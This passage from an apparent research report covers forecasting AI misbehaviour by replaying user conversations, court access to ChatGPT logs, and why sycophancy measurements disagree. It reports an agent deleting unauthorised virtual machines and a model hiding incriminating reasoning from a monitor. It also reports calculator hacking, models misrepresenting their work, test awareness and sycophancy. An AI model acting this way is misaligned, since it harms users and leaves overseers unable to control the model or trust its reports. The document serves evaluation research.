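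*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

The first factor is the effect of using old prefixes, since both sides use the same model and replay software. The second is the effect of the replay environment, since both sides use the same model and traffic. If Priya's museum search failed only because the replay software handled searches badly, that would add to the environment error. If GPT-5.4's users asked for fewer searches than GPT-5.2's, that would add to the prefix error. The two errors can also cancel by chance. If old prefixes halve a rate and the environment doubles it, the forecast will be exactly right.

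The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have accounted for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software than ChatGPT's users get, a problem they say they have since addressed.

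This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will do. But a developer can measure a model's environment error only by comparing replays with real traffic, which an unreleased model doesn't have. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases" in its estimates.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) deals with part of this problem by replaying the same kind of traffic with the old and new models and comparing the results. If the environment halves both counts, a true rise from 20 to 30 cases will appear as a rise from 10 to 15, which is still 50%. The comparison fails if the environment affects the models differently. Using this method, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of replies, up from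 0.05% with GPT-5.5. It also forecast that disallowed replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median environment error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. However, the company couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts it had published before the model's release, because it had since changed the replay software too much.

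### Simulating the tools

Priya's question needs one web search, but an AI agent working on software may use tools hundreds of times. Their results depend on files and online services that have probably changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could also cause the harm the test is supposed to predict, such as deleted data or leaked passwords.

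Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools by writing the result of each command the agent issues. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and replayed GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.5. They then gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked it to pick the real one. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one half the time.

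A basic simulator passed for real in only 11.6% of comparisons. The rate rose to 49.5% when the researchers gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, including the results its tools had returned
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to online services

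The original conversation is useful partly because it records failures, such as a lost connection. Models often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly, as in the invented reply to Priya, so some misbehaviour would not appear in a simulator whose tools always worked.

A score of 49.5% shows that the simulator fooled this particular judge, after the researchers had tuned it against that judge over eight rounds. When OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, replays by GPT-5.6 Sol passed for real 42% of the time. GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour on its own replayed tasks were close to its real ones, which is more reassuring than the judges' scores because a replay can look realistic and still give the wrong rate.

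At least one forecast of agents' behaviour has been roughly accurate. Replays suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model. OpenAI defines a severe action as one that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work.

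OpenAI calls the absolute rate low. The blogger thezvi disagrees in *GPT-5.6*, estimating that severe attempts to get around restrictions occur in about one task in 400. Whether that is low depends on how much damage each case does and how closely people supervise the agent, neither of which a replay measures.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol replayed the same 54,218 coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Because the tasks were identical, the gap can't be due to a difference in users, and it is too large to be chance.

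The comparison could still overstate the improvement. The monitor judges misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and the same system card says that Astra puts less incriminating information there than Sol does, so the monitor may have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour. thezvi had already objected to judging GPT-5.6 this way, arguing that relying on this method leads to models that hide what they are doing. Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags.

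### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers don't have access to ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can replay conversations from the public WildChat dataset. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

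Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* The WildChat conversations were two to three years old. In the sample used, about two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Even so, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That margin is wide, but the rates ranged over a factor of 10,000, so the predictions could often separate common failures from rare ones. Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one.

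The predictions were much worse for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. A few extreme cases may account for much of that figure, because a ratio can become very large when one of the rates is close to zero. But predictions were also significantly worse by a second measure, which allows for chance at low rates. WildChat contains few conversations of this kind, although they are a growing part of how people use AI.

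Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

### The match with Petri

Anyone can use WildChat, so it also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any reply that appeared to contain something misaligned. They compared the results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or undermining human oversight.

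Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and the two rankings were almost the same. Their rank correlation was 0.97, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models were in the same order in both. This is surprising because one test used mostly short, ordinary chats and the other used elaborate scenarios that few users would bring.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the tests. Ordinary replies may reveal a general tendency that also affects how a model behaves when the stakes are high. If so, a cheap test on everyday prompts could provide some evidence about dangerous behaviour without observing it. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. Both tests would then measure general quality, and their agreement would provide little evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour. They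 call the second explanation more cautious but don't know which is right.

Researchers could check this by taking models with similar rates of common faults and seeing whether their WildChat results still predict the most serious behaviour in Petri. The two tests might also agree because of differences in the models' ages. If newer models do better on almost everything, the tests will rank them similarly even if they measure unrelated things.

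The judge may also have been biased, because it was an OpenAI model grading OpenAI's models alongside its competitors'. Sheahan and Carroll describe this as possibly "marking its own homework". Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates.

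### Users who can't react

A replay ends after one reply. If the new model gives a museum's opening hours, the user can't respond that the museum's website lists different ones, so researchers can't see whether the model would apologise or insist. The earlier replies in the conversation also come from the old model, so a replay doesn't show how the new model's own replies would affect what users say. If the new model flatters people from the start, its users may be saying things by the tenth message that no user said to the old model.

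Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. The split of GPT-5.4's errors is better evidence of how much the missing reactions matter. Prefixes from GPT-5.4's own conversations contain its earlier replies and people's reactions to them, so the prefix error includes any error caused by leaving these out. The prefix error was never more than a factor of about 2.5, which suggests that, for these releases, the missing reactions mattered less than the replay software.

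Successive GPT-5 models are fairly similar, though, and a model that differed more from its predecessor might change people's behaviour more. Some kinds of harm may also depend more than others on how people react to the model. Emotional reliance may be one of them, because people usually become attached to a chatbot over many messages. Replay underestimated it threefold, and old prefixes could explain most, but not all, of that error.

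OpenAI also runs tests in which a simulated user responds to the model over a long conversation about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. These can show how a failure builds up, but OpenAI makes them deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often it happens.

### New uses and rare failures

Using the latest traffic should help replay reflect gradual changes in how people use a model, especially since rates can vary so much within one deployment. But if the change is sudden, such as a new model being able to make purchases for the first time, none of the old conversations would show what people ask it to buy.

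Measuring rare failures requires a large sample, and OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited a sample of about 700,000 real conversations, found no new kind of misbehaviour, and concluded that none occurred at a rate above roughly 0.003%. Misbehaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in the sample, with a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times. The researchers also assumed that the audit never misses a kind of misbehaviour that appears ten times or more, but one success with calculator hacking isn't enough to establish that.

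Even if that assumption holds, a failure just below the threshold could occur almost 3,000 times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. The stratified sampling that Williams and colleagues suggest would make some rare failures measurable. However, it would not reveal a failure that depends on an ability the old model lacked if no past conversation gives the new model a reason to use that ability.

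## Consent, data retention and court access to conversations

Replay, like every study of a company's traffic, depends on the company keeping its users' conversations and having terms that let it analyse them. Outside researchers mostly rely on volunteers and public collections. Newspapers that are suing OpenAI have obtained 20 million ChatGPT conversations by court order, far more than any of the outside studies described so far used.

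### What the companies' terms allow

The table gives the main rules for personal accounts at the end of 2025. The companies may have changed them since, and they had separate terms for business customers.

| Company | Trained on personal chats | How to opt out | How long it kept chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, by default | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deleted them, then up to 30 days |
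| Anthropic | If the user allowed it | Turn off the permission in the privacy settings | Up to five years with permission; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes, by default | Turn off "Keep Activity" | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that a human reviewer had seen |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes, by default in many countries | Turn off model training in the privacy settings | 18 months by default |

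Anthropic announced its five-year retention period in August 2025, along with a plan to train on personal chats with users' permission, which it hadn't normally done before. Existing users saw a pop-up with that permission already switched on, so some probably agreed without noticing. Longer storage would let researchers replay conversations from several years ago, but it also leaves more for a hacker to steal or a court to demand.

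Users who opt out of training may still have their conversations included in research. OpenAI excluded these users from its large studies of ChatGPT, but Anthropic describes its aggregate research with Clio as a general practice and doesn't mention a way to opt out on its help page about it.

### Three kinds of consent

Before typing anything, WildChat's users agreed to let their conversations be published. Their consent was informed, but knowing about the publication may have changed what they wrote.

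Paid donation avoids this problem because people hand over conversations they have already had. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used complete ChatGPT histories donated by people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers explained the study's aims to donors and paid them more than the local minimum wage. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026), the British company Stripe Partners used conversations from 2,626 people in the United States who had opted in through Measure Protocol, a data broker that paid them. Donors can still hold back if they have something to hide, and payment may persuade people who need the money to share more than they would like.

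Terms of service cover almost everyone who doesn't opt out, so relying on them gives researchers the most representative data. They are also the weakest form of consent, because people accept them once, usually without reading them, before anyone has designed the study. Whichever form researchers use, the people users write about, such as a partner or a landlord, haven't consented.

### Data protection law and ethics boards

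In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a conversation if someone could reasonably link it to a person. Anyone who analyses such data needs a legal basis, such as consent. Companies can also rely on *legitimate interests* if they can show that they need the data for a proper purpose and that users' interests don't outweigh that purpose. Public universities can often rely on their public task instead.

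The GDPR generally treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected the data, provided the organisation uses safeguards such as removing names. A company that lawfully stored chats to run its service may therefore be able to study them without asking users again.

Under the GDPR, using information about health, religion, politics or sex life needs a further justification, such as explicit consent or a legal exemption for research. This rule is hard to apply to chat logs because nobody knows which conversations contain such information until a person or a program has read them. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data, so whether it applies to a conversation with the names removed depends on whether that is enough to make the conversation anonymous.

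At American universities, an *institutional review board* examines the risks and consent arrangements of research on people before it begins. Federal rules require this review for most federally funded research, and many universities require it for other research too. A company that pays for a study of its own product generally doesn't need this approval. Zaman and Garimella had approval from a board. The Stripe Partners paper describes consent, payment and restricted access to the data, but doesn't mention a board.

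Extending these rules to companies might change less than it seems, because American rules often exempt existing data if researchers can't readily tell whose it is. A review board might therefore never examine a study of de-identified logs.

### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other publishers later joined. ChatGPT's logs could show how often it reproduces their work. The logs could also show how much of its use is unrelated to news, which helps OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use.

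Before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, a process called *discovery*. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang supervises discovery in this case. In an *Order* (2025) dated 13 May, she told OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented" privacy violation, according to Law360's *OpenAI* (2025).

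According to the Southern District of New York's *Order* (2025) of 16 May, OpenAI also argued that the small number of conversations it had destroyed couldn't add much to the tens of billions it already held. That argument is weaker if people don't delete chats at random, and someone who had used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall might be more likely than most to delete the conversation. Judge Wang refused to reconsider, and the duty to keep newly deleted chats lasted until September 2025.

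The two sides meanwhile negotiated the size of a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that these dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and included none from business, education or API customers.

They then disagreed about who could see the sample. In a brief to the district judge, OpenAI (2025) proposed searching it for runs of words that matched the publishers' articles and handing over only the relevant conversations. The publishers themselves estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200. Under this proposal, automated classifiers would describe the other conversations without anyone reading them.

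Searching for matching runs of words should find copied passages but would miss many close paraphrases. The publishers would also have had to trust the classifiers of OpenAI, the company they were suing. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, reasoning that those without copied text were relevant to OpenAI's defence. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she considered three safeguards sufficient: the smaller number of chats, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties could use them.

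OpenAI objected that a chat about someone's finances or immigration status is still private after their name is removed. It also cited a case from 2006, when AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names and two Times reporters identified one of them. The Times had successfully resisted handing over its own logs from OpenAI's models, partly to protect its reporting. The publishers dismissed the concern for users' privacy as "a pretext" (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

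On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders, calling them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had relied on an earlier ruling that protected wiretapped phone calls. Judge Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and the company kept them in the normal course of business.

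OpenAI had already handed over a version of the sample in December, but it contained more than 19 billion redactions, or nearly 1,000 per conversation. Judge Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January.

### Research data as evidence

In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI had apparently collected these conversations for its own tests. News Plaintiffs (2026) describe two de-identified collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats, that OpenAI had assembled in an internal project called Giraffe. The larger collection existed by June 2023, before the Times sued. OpenAI replied in May 2026 that the publishers had been able to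 inspect that collection for over a year.

In July, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden and destroyed evidence (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). They say it deleted billions of conversations, some after the order to keep them, and wrongly claimed that it couldn't search its logs. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million chats in its defence and to treat substantial copying as established. OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026).

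Part of this dispute is about whether the sample is biased. The publishers say OpenAI replaced over a million chats in the sample, about 5%, because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Suppose the original 20 million included 200 relevant conversations. If deletion had nothing to do with content, about ten of them would be lost, and the replacements would contain about as many. If relevant conversations were five times as likely to be deleted as the average, 50 would be lost and the replacements would contain only about eight, so the rate in the sample would be about a fifth too low.

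No ruling on the penalties appears to have been published by early November 2026. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were also still waiting for a decision on whether the judge could settle the main claims without a trial.

Collecting data for research doesn't generally protect it from court orders. A court can order a company to produce any relevant material it holds if the burden is proportionate, regardless of what the company has promised its users. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it also has to stop deleting evidence, so it has to limit what it keeps before then. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that companies shouldn't keep data for longer than they need it.

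Researchers could delete a study's conversations and keep only the labels and totals, but then nobody could check the grader's labels for mistakes, apply a better definition or replay the conversations with a new model.

### What logs reveal without names

Judge Wang's second safeguard was removing identifying details. Zaman and Garimella tested how much someone could still infer from such logs, using the histories of 1,057 donors who had also stated their age, gender and country. Of the 1.24 million donated messages, 34.5% contained personal information, and the median user revealed some within the first 14% of their history.

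The researchers had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, remove messages in which people described themselves, for example as "a 22-year-old student". The same model then guessed each person's characteristics from the remaining messages. The researchers scored the guesses with a weighted F1, which is 1 for perfect guesses and falls with missed cases and false matches.

| Characteristic | Weighted F1 | Main errors |
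|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | Misplaced about a quarter of Nigerians and half of Pakistanis, often as American or British |
| Gender | 0.76 | Took half of the women for men |
| Age group | 0.51 | Identified nobody aged 45 or over |

The first 5% of a history already contained most of the information about country and gender. The researchers read 600 of the model's explanations and found that it relied on stereotypes, such as taking technical questions as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American.

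The score for country may overstate what properly redacted logs would reveal. The filter covered statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity. The researchers describe their software for detecting place names as part of a separate count of disclosures, so a question about buses in Lagos might have stayed in the logs.

The study also doesn't show that anyone could name the donors, because millions of people are Nigerian men aged 25 to 34. But complete histories contain many more clues than nationality, gender and age, and a mistaken guess can also harm someone, for instance if an advertiser or employer acts on it. Among 212 Indian donors who also shared their Google and YouTube histories, chats were better for inferring age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for religion and income. The researchers also asked about caste but chose not to test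 whether a model could infer it, because they feared legitimising automated caste profiling.

These errors also matter for observational studies. Researchers who lack information about users might want a model to guess it so that they can reweight their sample. If a group were 40% women and the model mistook half the women for men, it would report 20% women, even if it classified every man correctly.

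### Who can check the companies' findings

Keeping outsiders away from conversations protects people who never expected strangers to read them, but it also leaves companies to measure their own models' faults and decide what to publish. In January 2024, OpenAI called the reproduction of news articles "a rare bug". If 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations are relevant to the publishers' claims, ten billion conversations would include 100,000 to 600,000 relevant ones. That could reasonably be called either rare or a lot of copying. Nobody outside the company could have estimated the percentage or the total without the logs.

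Outside researchers can already have a company run their questions on its users' conversations and return only totals, as Anthropic did for groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR. This exposes very little about users, but the groups couldn't check how the conversations were labeled. Data donation requires only an export button from the company, and donors can let researchers read their chats. It's much less useful for studying rare failures, because few people donate.

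A third option is to let independent auditors read a small random sample under supervision. The lawsuit shows that such access is technically possible. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes controls designed to stop the Times copying or printing conversations that aren't directly relevant. An auditor would need far fewer than 20 million conversations. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 rated about 1,140 conversations as severe for reality distortion. An auditor who read 200 of these, chosen at random, could estimate the share of wrong ratings to within about 7 percentage points, which would settle much of the doubt about the 0.076% figure.

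Strangers would read about some of the worst moments in 200 people's lives. Anthropic could ask those people for consent first, but the ones who refused might have had the most serious conversations. To ask them, it would also have to relink the conversations to their accounts.

Companies might not volunteer for such audits. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest online platforms and search engines. A similar right covering chatbots in general would let researchers study questions that a company would rather avoid. Regulators would still have to decide who qualifies and who is liable for a leak.

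Other proposals would protect conversations from the courts. Sam Altman argued in June 2025 that conversations with an AI should have a legal privilege comparable to those with a lawyer or a doctor. Users would benefit, but if a company could invoke the privilege on their behalf, it could also withhold evidence about its own product. American health research already uses a narrower protection called *certificates of confidentiality*, which shield identifiable, sensitive data about participants from most legal demands. A similar rule for chat logs could protect the copies that auditors and researchers hold while leaving the company's own records open to discovery.

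## Why results on sycophancy and values disagree

In one test of sycophancy, chatbots changed their answers under challenge in about 58% of cases. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The two studies may have measured different behaviour, models or situations. To find out, a researcher can match them on five points in turn: the definition of the behaviour, the grader, the model version, the contexts and the mix of users. Only a difference that remains after all five is a real disagreement between the methods. The definition has to come first, because correcting a grader's errors is pointless if the two graders were looking for different things.

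### What the sycophancy figures count

The 58% comes from *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test that Pulipaka and colleagues later replicated. Fanous and colleagues challenged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the models changed their answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right in 58.19% of 15,345 graded replies.

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, gave ten models classification tasks and then challenged each answer. The models changed 46% of their answers on average across five different challenges. The question in the paper's title, on its own, changed 27.3% of answers, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57.3%.

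Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice instead of facts. Across 11 models, AI endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models on 2,000 Reddit posts by people who had asked whether they were in the wrong and whom other Reddit users had judged to be at fault. On average, the models told 51% of these people that they were not in the wrong.

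Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million Claude chats from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000 chats, of which 37,657 were from people asking what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether Claude had pushed back where necessary, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoken frankly.

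| Study | What counts as sycophancy | Cases in which the user challenges the model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanous and colleagues | The answer changes between right and wrong | All | 58% |
| Laban and colleagues | The answer changes | All | 46% |
| Cheng and colleagues, Reddit posts | The model clears someone whom Reddit users blamed | None | 51% |
| Anthropic, all guidance | Excessive agreement or praise | About 16% | 9% |
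| Anthropic, relationships | Excessive agreement or praise | 21% | 25% |
| Anthropic, spirituality | Excessive agreement or praise | Not published | 38% |

### Matching the definition and the grader

Most of the answer changes that SycEval counted as sycophancy were corrections. Models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.52% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.66%. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that the test also misses flattery that leaves the answer unchanged, which Anthropic's grader was meant to detect.

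If only changes from a right answer to a wrong one count, SycEval's rate falls from 58% to about 15%. That 15% is a share of all cases, including those where the model's first answer was wrong. If half of the first answers were right, the models would have abandoned about 29% of those. A researcher comparing SycEval with another study therefore has to check which cases each percentage is based on.

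The same problem affects another of Cheng and colleagues' results. They gave the models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone, and reported an endorsement rate of 47%. That rate covers only replies that explicitly took a position, and the median model took one only 1,432 times. A model that took a position that often and endorsed the action in 47% of those replies would have endorsed it in about 10% of all its replies. Neutral replies can be sycophantic too, so 10% may understate sycophancy, but it is more comparable to Anthropic's 9% than the 47% is.

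Different definitions of sycophancy can reverse how models rank. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT, a test of undue validation in personal advice. They reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and found that 44 covered models giving in on checkable claims, while only 12 covered direct praise of the user. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy was a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about whether softened criticism or a reassuring tone counts as sycophancy.

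The next step is to match the graders. The replication of SycEval showed that changing the grader alone can more than halve the rate. Anthropic checked a small subset of its grader's labels by hand but gives no error rates in its main account. If the grader caught 90% of sycophantic chats and wrongly flagged 3% of the others, the true rate would be about 7% for all guidance and 25% for relationships. Errors of that size would matter for the overall rate but could hardly explain the high rate for relationships, unless the grader made far more mistakes on that topic.

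The 38% for spirituality is harder to interpret because a grader has to decide whether Claude should have challenged the belief behind a question, such as what a dream means for someone's spiritual path. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by having a grader classify each claim before judging the reply. One category is for claims based on faith or values, which can't be checked against evidence. The grader matched the majority view of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. If Anthropic used such a category, the rate for spirituality might be quite different.

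### Matching the model and the context

The early benchmark figures are out of date. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, once plainly and once with a supposed expert confidently claiming that a wrong option was right. GPT-4 chose the expert's wrong answer 80% of the time, GPT-5 4% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at most 11% of the time. A comparison between a 2023 benchmark and 2026 conversations could therefore show a large drop in sycophancy that comes from newer models rather than from the difference in method.

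Context also made a large difference for GPT-4, which changed only 12.8% of its answers in the experiment by Laban and colleagues, compared with the 80% in PARROT. The two experiments used different questions and perhaps different versions of GPT-4. But PARROT's expert also named a particular wrong answer, while the challenges from Laban and colleagues only expressed doubt.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that this difference distorts one of SycEval's results. SycEval compared objections in the user's first message with objections made after the model's answer. On mathematics, it found more sycophancy when the objection came first (61.75% against 56.52%) and attributed this to timing. However, SycEval used objections of four strengths, and at the two weakest, the early objection named an answer while the late one only told the model that it was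 wrong. At those strengths, the comparison therefore varied both the timing and whether the objection named an answer.

Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer. Naming an answer was enough to make models adopt the user's answer more often, by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both versions named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons, with models giving in less to early objections than to late ones. The researchers tested only small open-weight models, so they can't say how much of SycEval's original gap came from naming. Their result means that a benchmark's overall rate depends on how many of its objections name an answer, though it doesn't invalidate the 58% as a count.

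They also moved an instruction to reply concisely, placing it in the original question instead of the objection. This reduced the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B abandoned right answers from 54.7% to 42.8%, but did not change the rate for Qwen3-4B. Few people would consider the position of that instruction part of a sycophancy test.

Every SycEval case contains an objection, so the fairest comparison is with the guidance chats in which users pushed back. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of those, close to SycEval's 15% for harmful changes. The match is partly coincidence, because SycEval tested older models on factual questions and Anthropic graded advice.

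The Reddit result may also be compatible with Anthropic's figures. Everyone who wrote those posts was in the wrong, at least according to other Reddit users, but many people who ask Claude about a relationship are not. If about half of these users were in the wrong, and Claude sided with that half as often as the models in that test did but was never sycophantic otherwise, its sycophancy rate would be 25%.

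The last difference is the mix of users. Benchmarks use scripts instead of real users, and Anthropic studied only people who use Claude. The same model may also respond differently when it has information about the user. In tests on 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A benchmark without profiles could therefore underestimate sycophancy in a chatbot that stores information about its users.

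Differences in definition, model version and context can probably explain most of the gap between 58% and 9%. Checking whether they explain all of it would require giving the same challenges to the Claude models people were using in March and April 2026, and applying one grader to both sets of replies. Without that check, these figures are weak evidence that benchmarks overestimate sycophancy.

Cheng and colleagues also ran randomised experiments to test how sycophancy affects users, which Anthropic's transcripts can't show. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better.

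### Why relationship chats had a higher rate

Relationship chats made up 12% of the guidance chats in Anthropic's study but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship chats, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all guidance chats, sycophancy occurred in 18% of those with pushback and 9% of those without. Sycophancy might be more common in relationship chats because users push back more often.

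The published rates show that this can explain very little. If pushback were the only difference, the expected rates would be

relationships: 0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% = 10.9%

other areas: 0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 9% = 10.4%

The extra pushback adds about half a percentage point. The actual rate for relationships was 25%, which is 16 points above the 9% for all guidance. Since that 9% includes the relationship chats, the average for the other areas must be nearer 7%, making the gap about 18 points. (The expected rates are both above 9%, so Anthropic's published figures don't fit together perfectly, and rounding doesn't fully explain why.)

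Even if pushback always turned a good reply into a sycophantic one, the six extra points of pushback could add at most six points of sycophancy, so most of the gap must come from something else. Pushback might have a much stronger effect in relationship chats, or Claude might be more sycophantic in them from the start, perhaps because it gets only one side of the story. The form of the exchange may matter too. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites work by Kim and Khashabi, who found that models were more sycophantic when a user's objection came as conversational feedback than as part of an evaluation task.

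It also isn't clear that pushback causes sycophancy. People who push back may have told a more one-sided story or be more upset, and either could affect Claude's replies. Another problem is that the grader checked, among other things, whether Claude kept to its position when challenged. Claude can fail that check only if someone challenges it, so chats with pushback have an extra way to be graded as sycophantic.

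To settle this, researchers could take a random sample of real guidance chats and cut each one off after Claude's first assessment. They would then continue each chat once with an objection that contains no new facts and once with a neutral message of similar length, and have Claude reply several times to each. The grader would judge only the new reply, by a standard that applies equally to both versions, such as whether the reply gives a verdict that the user's account can't support. The effect of pushback would be the difference between the two versions in how often replies fail that standard.

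Running the experiment separately for relationships and other topics would also help explain the gap. Suppose 22% of relationship replies were sycophantic after a neutral message and 31% after pushback, compared with 6% and 15% for other topics. Pushback would then raise sycophancy by nine points in both cases, but it would not explain why sycophancy is more common in relationship chats.

Researchers have already used parts of this design on factual questions. In the 1.2 million trials of *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a false medical claim appeared either in the first question or after the model had answered. In the second case, the researchers kept only the trials in which the first answer was correct, so any change was clearly for the worse. This also removed the questions the model found hardest, so it is risky to compare the rates for the two cases directly. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025)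 collected conflicting answers to the same question and used one to challenge the other, which gave the model an actual argument to consider.

### The stress test on newer models

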